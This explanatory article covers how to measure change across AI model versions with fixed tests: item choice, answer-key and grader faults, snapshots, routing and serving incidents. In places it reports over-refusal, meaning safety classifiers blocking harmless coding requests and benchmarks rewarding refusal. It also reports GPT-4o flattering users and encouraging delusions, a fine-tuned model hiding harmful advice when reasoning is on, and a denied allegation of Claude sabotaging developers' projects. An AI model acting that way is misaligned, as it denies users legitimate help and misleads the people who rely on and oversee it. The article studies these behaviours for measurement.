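# Measuring capability change across successive versions of an AI model family with a fixed test

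## What a fixed test of successive versions measures

A fixed test is a set of questions, instructions and scoring rules that an examiner keeps unchanged while giving it to successive versions of an AI model. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers replace them several times a year, and a fixed test is the obvious way for people who rely on them to find out what changed. The scores, listed in order of release, serve as a record of change, but they need careful interpretation.

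### A radiology examination for three models

Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, gave three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) the examination that oral radiologists in Japan sit for board certification. The researchers used the written papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022, each with 50 text-only questions in Japanese. Each question has five choices and an instruction to pick one, two, three or all of the correct ones. The society that runs the examination publishes the questions and the 70% pass mark but not the answers, so four certified specialists independently worked out a key and then discussed their differences. The researchers dropped one question on which the specialists never agreed, leaving 149.

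The researchers typed each question into ChatGPT by hand, with no special prompt, in October 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and in September 2025 for GPT-5. GPT-3.5 got 40.3% right, GPT-4 67.8% and GPT-5 76.5%. Blind guessing would earn about 15%. GPT-5 cleared the pass mark on all three exam papers, while GPT-4 cleared it only on the 2021 paper and GPT-3.5 on none.

| Questions | Number | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct | GPT-5 correct |
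|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| 2021 paper | 50 | 21 | 37 | 39 |
| 2022 paper | 50 | 18 | 31 | 36 |
| Pick one | 81 | 34 | 67 | 67 |
| Pick two | 41 | 19 | 21 | 32 |
| Pick three | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Pick all that are correct | 19 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| All questions | 149 | 60 | 101 | 114 |

Because all three models answered the same questions, Takeshita and colleagues could compare them question by question, which is called a paired comparison. They first used Cochran's Q test and found that the three success rates differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). They then compared each pair of models with McNemar's test, which excludes the questions that both models got right or both got wrong and checks whether each model answered about half of the remaining questions correctly. Because running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, they adjusted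 for this with Holm's method.

The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was significant at p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the researchers ran the default version of McNemar's test in R, the statistics program they used, GPT-5 must have got 25 items right that GPT-4 missed and missed 12 that GPT-4 got right. One fewer correct answer from GPT-5 would have raised p above 0.05, so a single error in the reconstructed answer key could change whether the difference is significant. The gain of 41 items from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is large enough to remain significant if one answer changed.

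### Why the questions have to stay the same

If the researchers had given GPT-4 the 2021 exam paper and GPT-5 the 2022 one, as one would with human candidates in successive years, the scores would have fallen slightly, from 37 out of 50 to 36. *Multiple Large Language Models' Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 400 points on the 2022 exam paper and GPT-4 scored 401 on the 2023 one, which looks like no progress. But when both models took the same exam paper, GPT-4 led by 66 points in 2022 and by 59 in 2023.

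The arithmetic behind this is short. Score each item 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write *a* for the older version's result and *b* for the newer version's. Over *n* items,

change in score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*b* − *a*).

Each bracketed term compares two versions' answers to the same question. Items that both versions get wrong, or both get right, contribute nothing, so differences in difficulty between papers cancel.

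Even with a fixed test, the measured change depends on the mix of items. GPT-5 scored 8.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on this examination overall, but the two tied on the pick-one questions, with 67 of 81 each. The whole gain of 13 items came from questions with two or three answers. An examination made up only of pick-one questions would have shown no change between these versions, and one made up only of pick-two questions would have shown a gain of 27 percentage points.

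### What the names stand for

A model family is the set of successive releases that a vendor presents as a line, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each release is a version. The vendor decides what belongs to the line, and the order of succession may be less simple than the version numbers. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue also lists GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 Preview, all of which the radiology series left out. GPT-5 also has more than one predecessor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published with the release, the fast GPT-5 model succeeds GPT-4o, while the slower reasoning model succeeds o3, which never carried the GPT name.

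So the size of the measured improvement depends heavily on which earlier version is used for comparison. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* used a Polish gastroenterology examination from spring 2025 and found GPT-5 only marginally ahead, with no statistically significant difference. That was a different examination in a different specialty, so the result doesn't show what GPT-4o would have scored on the Japanese examinations. It does suggest that some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came with the releases in between.

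A snapshot is a version that the vendor serves under a dated or otherwise pinned name and says will not change, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5* reference page. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the vendor currently serves. For example, requests to the alias gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A name's format alone doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

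The harness is the software around the model that sends the prompts, supplies any tools, sets limits and collects the answers. In the radiology series, a person did most of this manually. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness that runs a test from the harness that lets a model act as an agent, using tools over many steps. It adds that a test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together.

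Two common settings are reasoning effort and sampling temperature. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from none to max, and the available levels and the default depend on the model. Sampling temperature controls randomness. A language model writes by scoring the possible next pieces of text and drawing one of them, and the temperature sets how strongly this favours the pieces with the highest scores. Anthropic's *Glossary* associates low temperatures with the most probable phrasing and answers. Real Python notes that even at a temperature of zero, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

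### Change across releases, and drift under one name

A fixed test can measure how far a new release differs from the last one. The radiology series measures this, and so does *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which put 615 questions on analytical business work to four OpenAI releases. The mean score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer versions do not always score higher. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed several lines of openly available chat models across fixed tests of trustworthiness, and scores fell in 47.5% of the 40 steps from one generation to the next.

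An examiner can also test whether one named service stays the same between releases. The examiner hopes to find no change, and any steady movement is called drift. Testing each version once, as in the radiology series, can't detect drift. Tu and colleagues, in *ChatLog* (2023), sent the same 1,000 questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo three times each day because the default temperature made the answers vary. Vendors do change services without announcing it. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-4's March and June snapshots in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), a dispute followed over whether the model had got worse.

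The two questions also work better with different test items. Anthropic advises teams that build agents to use hard tasks with a low initial pass rate to find out what a system can do, and tasks with a pass rate near 100% to check that it still does what it used to. As the models improve over a series of versions, tasks of the first kind can become tasks of the second.

Drift can also affect a comparison of releases. If an examiner tests one version in 2023 and its successor in 2025, the old score describes whatever model was served under the old name in 2023. The business benchmark avoided most of this problem by testing all four models retrospectively. Its makers chose OpenAI's family because they could still access every version they wanted.

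### The model and the product

The radiology researchers typed their questions into the ChatGPT product. At launch, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit, and OpenAI continued to train the router on live data. Takeshita and colleagues identify their model only as GPT-5, without reporting a mode or snapshot, so the 149 answers may have come from more than one model.

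The product through which a model is tested can make a large difference to its results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same 14 conversation openers through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that developers' programs use. They scored the replies for flattery, encouragement of delusions and similar faults, and for helpful acts such as urging the user to seek support. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. OpenAI had presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the website's models. The study is small, with 56 conversations in all and only moderate agreement between the human graders, but it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to grading.

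Testing through the API reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause minor differences in what users see.

### Capability and behaviour

Capability is what a model can do under conditions that bring out its best performance. Behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt and setup. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) drew this distinction in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A chatbot's model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Companies regularly follow this with fine-tuning, which is cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a given model's capabilities to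 stay roughly the same while its behaviour changed. This expectation applies to updates of an existing model and doesn't extend to a new release, which may involve new pre-training.

A change of setting alone can alter a model's behaviour, so a test run in only one setting can miss part of it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew.

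Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that English translations and better prompts might have raised the radiology scores, so GPT-5's 76.5% measures how it answered plain Japanese questions in September 2025 and doesn't establish how well it could have done. The gain is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on pick-one questions and much better on pick-two questions. Perhaps it knew no more radiology and simply checked the choices more carefully, as one would expect if it reasoned before answering. The researchers think GPT-4 was already good enough for simple questions and the harder formats needed GPT-5. Neither account explains why the two models tied, at 9 of 19, on the questions that asked for every correct choice.

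### What a fixed test leaves free

Even when the questions, instructions and scoring rules are fixed, other things can affect the score: the snapshot behind the model name, the product around the model, the reasoning effort and temperature, the available tools, the person or program that applies the scoring rules, and chance. Training data can also differ between versions. The Japanese questions were public, though the official answers were not, and discussion of them had more time to enter the training data of a model released in 2025 than of one released in 2023. The way the questions are presented can affect the score more than the version does. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, GPT-4 scored 82.8% on a periodontology examination when it received the questions one at a time and 78.1% when it received the full test at once. GPT-5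 scored 84.3% and 80.9%, so GPT-4 on single questions outscored GPT-5 on the full test.

### Who runs such series

Vendors run fixed tests on successive versions, usually to accompany a release. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, for example, compares the new model with Opus 4.6 on the company's automated audit of misaligned behaviour. A vendor knows exactly which version it tested, but it also chooses which results to publish. Academic examiners favour professional examinations, which have a pass mark and sometimes human scores for comparison. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, Meyer, Riese and Streichert (2024) gave both models 937 questions from the German medical licensing examination and recorded the dated ChatGPT version each time. GPT-3.5 answered 58% correctly and GPT-4 answered 85%. Independent monitors, such as the *ChatLog* team, test the same service repeatedly.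 Individuals, including hobbyists, also run series of tests. Sam Paech, who works independently, built Spiral-Bench, the set of simulated conversations from which Kirgis and colleagues took their 14 openers.

Academic test series tend to be behind the newest model by the time they are published. Takeshita and colleagues tested GPT-5 in September 2025 and published in August 2026. OpenAI had rolled out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT the month before, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

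## Choosing the questions and freezing the scoring

An examiner has to choose the questions and set the scoring rules before testing the first model version, because changing either partway through the series would break the comparison between versions.

### What the questions should sample

A new version can look better or worse than the old one depending on which ability is tested. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score rose by 1.4 percentage points on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, but fell by 4.1 points on hard olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and by 3.9 points on IFBench, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions. The size of the overall fall depends on the weighting. It is about 1 point if every question counts equally and 2.2 points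 if each test does. The examiner should therefore fix the mix of questions and their weights in advance, and report each ability separately.

The questions should also resemble the work the examiner cares about, and favoring questions that are easy to mark tends to make them less representative of that work. The research group Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, is a somewhat biased sample of real coding because its makers kept tasks with clearly written descriptions.

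### How many questions, and how hard

As the formula for the change in score implies, only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the change. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, two versions get the same 60 questions right and the same 15 wrong. Of the remaining 25, 10 are answered correctly only by the older version and 15 only by the newer one, so the newer version leads by 75 to 70. If the examiner deletes the 75 questions on which the versions agree, the newer version still leads by five questions, 15 to 10, but the gain rises from 5 percentage points to 20.

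A long test may therefore contain few useful questions. Before their main study, Xu and Wu drew 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks and gave each of the three models ten tries. They counted the questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Omni-MATH's hard set had 21, SuperGPQA 13, GPQA Diamond 8 and MMLU-Pro only 2. At that rate, 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions would supply about 67 useful ones for these models. The criterion misses questions that one version always fails and the next always passes.

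Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human examinations, expresses the value of a question as a formula:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).

*P* is the chance that a given model answers correctly, and *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply that chance rises with ability. The product *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and 0.0475 when *P* is 95%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks with over 5,000 questions. Three tests of 25 questions each were enough to recover the three main traits that the benchmarks measured. Some methods, such as the one in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), select different questions for each model. This requires fewer questions but gives up the paired comparison.

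*P* also changes over a series of versions, so a test meant to last needs both very hard tasks and tasks that models nearly always pass, the two kinds described in Anthropic's advice to agent builders.

### The price of borderline questions

Keeping only the questions on which the current version is unreliable selects partly for luck. Suppose a version has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The examiner runs them once and keeps the 30 or so that it failed. On a second run, the same version will get about 21 of those 30 right, so a successor with exactly the same ability would seem to have improved from 0% to 70%.

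Choosing questions with mixed results is less drastic but has the same flaw. With three tries, a question that the version passes 90% of the time has a 27% chance of showing at least one pass and one failure. If it does, it will look borderline, but the version will still pass it 90% of the time on retest. The score on the chosen questions therefore moves towards the version's average on the whole pool, an effect known as regression to the mean.

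Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a large effect of this kind in SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without written instructions called skills. The benchmark had at most three runs per condition. On tasks that an agent had passed at least 80% of the time without skills, adding them seemed to lower scores by 16.1 points. On runs that Zhang and Long had not used to select the tasks, the drop was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar problem with discrimination. They picked the 25 most discriminating questions using half of their models, then re-estimated discrimination using the other half. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another, though a statistical correction for small samples raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

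To correct for luck, testers can choose questions with one batch of runs, discard those runs and test every version afresh. A second bias remains. Questions chosen because they are hard for GPT-5.5 will include some that are hard for that version in particular, which makes its successor's improvement look larger than it is. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar and translation benchmark, used a panel of models to help select its items and then checked whether this had lowered the scores of related models. OpenAI's models did no better on items chosen without GPT-4o. Google's models scored 0.022 higher on items chosen without the Google model on the panel, but this was less than the sampling noise. These results are fairly reassuring about related models, but anyone testing a single family would still do better to choose questions with several versions, or with models from outside the family.

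Borderline and hard questions also contain more faults, because a question with a wrong answer key looks like a hard question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, or 25 to 50 of its 500 tasks. The two reviews may have applied different standards, but most of the questions in a test built from those 138 tasks would have been faulty.

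### Public or private questions

Public questions let outsiders check the answer key and repeat the test on other models, but the questions can end up in the training data of later versions. Private questions reduce that risk, though each run through a vendor's service still sends them to the vendor, and outsiders can't find mistakes in them. They are also expensive. For OpenAI's GDPval, for example, experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the results. An examiner who keeps a test private can still publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, as evidence that the questions haven't changed.

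### Balancing and checking the answer key

If most answers in the key are the same, a change in how often a model gives that answer can look like a change in ability. If 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, a model that guesses yes half the time scores about 50%, while a successor that guesses yes 90% of the time scores about 74%. With 50 questions of each kind, both would score about 50%. The best-known case is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 set of prime-number questions, in which every number was prime. For the same reason, the correct answers in a multiple-choice test should be spread evenly over the letters.

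Safety tests similarly need to balance harmful requests with harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). On a test with only harmful requests, a version that refuses more of everything would look like an improvement.

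The answer key also needs checking. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong keys in nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones do, so the key is suspect when this pattern reverses. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspect, 95% had wrong keys, although that figure rests mostly on GPT-5.4's judgement of which keys were wrong. An examiner without statistical software can instead count how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, which did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

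Land and Bikel traced the errors to mechanical rules for making answer keys, mistakes copied from older benchmarks, and questions with no single best answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that this kind of audit misses a bad question if all the models happen to agree with the bad key. The paper also shows how much errors matter near the top of the scale. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of faulty questions exceeded the share that frontier models of the time got wrong.

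### When a fault turns up midway

Someone will eventually find a wrong answer in the key after several versions have taken the test. Correcting it only for later versions would create a jump in the series. *HLE-Verified* (2026) suggests how large such a jump could be. It scored eight models on the original and a corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The corrections raised scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with faulty problems or answers.

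It is safer to leave the frozen set and its scores alone and add a second analysis that applies the corrected key to every version. If only the key was wrong, the stored answers can be rescored. If the wording was wrong, the second analysis can drop the item for all versions, since older versions may no longer be available to answer a reworded question. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of a clinical benchmark, favors keeping impossible questions and changing their key to "not available". That suits a new test better than an existing series, because the audit also proposes telling models that they may abstain, which changes the instructions.

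Keeping the original analysis also protects against a bias in the search for faults. People look hardest at the questions that a favoured version got wrong, so corrections made one at a time tend to help that version. Readers can see this bias if the corrections are logged. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records when each fault was discovered, which results it affected, and the scores before and after the repair. In one entry, a step meant to change the labels on answer choices had no effect on multiple-choice benchmarks because the code that built the prompts never read the new labels.

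### Four ways of marking

Exact-match scoring compares an answer with the key by a fixed rule. It is inexpensive and repeatable, but it doesn't separate errors of knowledge from errors of format. On IFBench, Xu and Wu marked the same answers by a strict rule and by a loose one that forgives surface formatting. Sol's score fell 3.9 points under the strict rule but only 0.04 under the loose one. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, format failures rose from 771 for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for Sol, while wrong answers barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. The decline matters to a company whose software reads the output, but hardly at all to a person reading the replies. An examiner should choose the main rule beforehand and report results under both.

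Faulty scoring rules can invalidate more questions than wrong answer keys do. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored by HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and found about 30 invalid. Grading faults accounted for 93.3% of those, and wrong answer keys for 3.3%.

Unit tests are small programs that run a model's code and check what it does. They should accept any working solution, but they often enforce details missing from the task description. One SWE-bench Verified task fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and its human reviewers judged 249 of them broken. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test expected two. Zhang and Long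 found a subtler case in SkillsBench by running the grader. The task requires the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary, to within 0.01 km. Depending on the map projection, the answer is 3,553, 3,878 or 4,153 km, and the prompt doesn't specify which projection the grader requires. Unit tests can also pass code containing new bugs that nobody wrote a test for.

Human graders can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form and judge things that no program can check, such as whether advice is sensible. But they cost the most, they disagree with one another, and the people who marked the first version may not be available to mark the fifth. OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks needed at least six engineers per task.

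A model grader, often called an LLM judge, marks answers according to written instructions. It can grade free text at a small fraction of the cost of human graders. But the grader is also one version in a vendor's model family, and updating it changes the scoring method.

### What happens when the grader changes

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) examines the effects of such updates on LLM judges. The judges were 23 model versions from four families (Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama), and they graded how relevant a passage of text is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. The study compared their grades with those of human assessors on two public collections, from 2019 and 2020. The prompts stayed fixed, and the temperature was always zero.

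One of the two designs tested, UMBRELA, uses a single prompt to get a grade. The other, EXAM, first has a model write exam questions for each query, then has the judge rate how well the passage answers each one, and converts the ratings into a grade. The earliest version in each line wrote the questions and all later versions reused them, so only the judging could change.

| Change of judge | UMBRELA: exact agreement with humans, 2019 collection | EXAM: exact agreement with humans, 2019 collection |
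|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.8% to 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Llama3-8B to Llama3.1-8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

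Newer judges were sometimes better and sometimes much worse, and the same update could help under one design and hurt under the other. The totals also didn't show how individual grades changed. Under UMBRELA, Llama 3.1 agreed with the humans far more often than Llama 3, but 6.7% of all pairs were ones that Llama 3 had graded correctly and Llama 3.1 got wrong. For GPT-5 Mini, that share was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as over a quarter of the older judge's correct grades, but their figures are consistent only if the percentages are shares of all pairs, in which case the newer judge got nearly half of those correct grades wrong.

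Random variation can't explain much of this. Three repeats with the Gemini Flash judges had a standard deviation below 0.1 points. The researchers didn't repeat the GPT runs, but GPT-5 Mini's fall of about 20 points appeared in both collections. The study covers only search relevance, and other kinds of marking may be steadier.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines a different task, scoring machine-learning research proposals, and distinguishes three ways a new judge can differ from the old one: it may be stricter or more lenient throughout, rank the answers differently, or stop telling them apart. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the main pool of proposals. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 partway through a series could therefore make the next version tested look worse when it wasn't. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so newer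 judges aren't reliably stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific justification for each.

### Keeping the grader still

The examiner should hold the grader fixed as carefully as the test, by using a snapshot of the model and recording its settings and full instructions. The instructions matter as much as the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a change of grading policy by giving the same grader a harsher prompt. A downloadable model is the safest choice of grader, because the examiner can keep the files and a vendor can't alter or withdraw them.

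The examiner should also keep every raw answer, including those that seemed impossible to mark. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 of their answers, along with the request settings, the model names returned by the service and the timestamps. Anyone can now mark those answers by a different rule without access to the original models.

When the grader has to change, the new one should re-mark the whole series from the first version. Adjusting the old marks by a constant takes less work but doesn't work well. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion between old and new graders for the Qwen and Gemma families, and it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. They recommend testing the new grader before the switch with about 200 calls on a varied set of answers of known quality. If it can't tell the good answers from the bad ones, it shouldn't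 be used for marking.

Even a fully pinned grader can become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed grader may agree less with people because the material it marks has changed, and each new version of a model may write in a way that the grader has not marked before. People should therefore mark a sample of every version's answers, without knowing which version wrote them, and compare their marks with the grader's.

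## Establishing which version was tested

With the questions and the marking fixed, the examiner still has to establish which model produced the answers. The name in the request does not fully identify the model. A name such as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a set of weights and everything the vendor has built around them, and vendors have changed nearly every part of that without changing the name.

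### What can change beneath a name

The weights are the innermost layer. Anthropic promises to keep them fixed for each model ID, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name in the year after its May 2024 launch, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Each update involved new fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the base model on example answers, then has it write responses to prompts, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely.

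Identical weights can also give different answers on different hardware. A server rounds the probabilities from which the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word). In the 16-bit format that Claude models use for this step, probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3009 both round to 0.3008. In a 32-bit format, the first stays higher. One different token early in an answer can change the rest of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that each needs its own optimisations. The company says it holds all three to strict standards of equivalence.

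A model runs with a system prompt (standing instructions that a product adds before the user's message), a default reasoning effort and a harness, and a vendor can change any of these without changing the weights. Defaults also differ between versions. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a default effort of high for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so an examiner who leaves the setting alone tests the two models at different effort levels.

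Finally, the request may not reach the model the examiner named. A router may choose between models, as in ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, or a safeguard may intercept the request.

### When a weaker model answers

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers screen each prompt and flag those related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the launch, a setting determines whether a flagged prompt is refused or answered by Opus 4.8, and users see a message when Opus 4.8 responds. Anthropic said the safeguards are triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

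That average is a poor guide to any particular test, since a cybersecurity test would trigger the classifiers far more often than a history test. If they flag a share *r* of the items,

measured score = (1 − *r*) × *F* + *r* × *O*,

where *F* is Fable 5's score on the items it answers itself and *O* is Opus 4.8's score on the flagged ones. Suppose the classifiers flag 20% of the items, Fable 5 gets 80% of its share right and Opus 4.8 gets 60% of the rest. The measured score is 76%. If the examiner has chosen refusals instead and marks them wrong, it is 64%. With no safeguards it would be 80%, provided the flagged items are no harder than the others. An examiner could publish any of these as the score of Claude Fable 5.

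The share *r* can also change while the model's name stays the same. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so coding scores from before and after the redeployment aren't directly comparable. Examiners also can't rely on being notified of every change. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted hiding limits on AI-research requests to Fable 5 in June.

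Two names can also refer to the same model. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so a difference between their scores would come from the safeguards.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

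On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium, with much shorter waits. A dialog in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and has since set Opus 4.7's default to xhigh, a level above high.

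The caching fault began on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it did so again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April in version 2.1.101.

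Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and, with it, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. The instruction affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April in version 2.1.116.

Anthropic published a figure for only one loss, a 3% drop on one evaluation caused by the brevity instruction, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company didn't name the evaluation or specify whether it meant percentage points.

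Internal tests missed the faults for different reasons. Several weeks of testing before release showed no fall in scores from the brevity instruction. A drop appeared only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the caching fault because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week. Most fixed tests would have missed this fault too, since they open a new session for each question and finish it without a break.

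Anthropic says that the API was unaffected. If so, weekly tests of Opus 4.6 through the API, with the effort set explicitly, would have shown no change from these causes, even though users of the product were right that it had got worse. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code in February and Opus 4.7 there on 17 April compared the two versions under different system prompts. The 3% drop is as large as some of the gains between releases that such tests are meant to measure.

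### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded the API's answers from several pinned snapshots. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

| Fault | Model | Began | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, complete by 18 September |
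| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25–26 August | 4 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Opus 3 (probably) | 25–26 August | 12 September |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the service with a much longer input limit. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If requests were misrouted at random, someone who ran a 300-item test in that hour would have got about 48 answers from the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that began on the wrong server tended to stay there. The share was much lower on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude,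 where it never exceeded 0.18%.

A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips caused the corrupted output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and syntax errors turned up in code.

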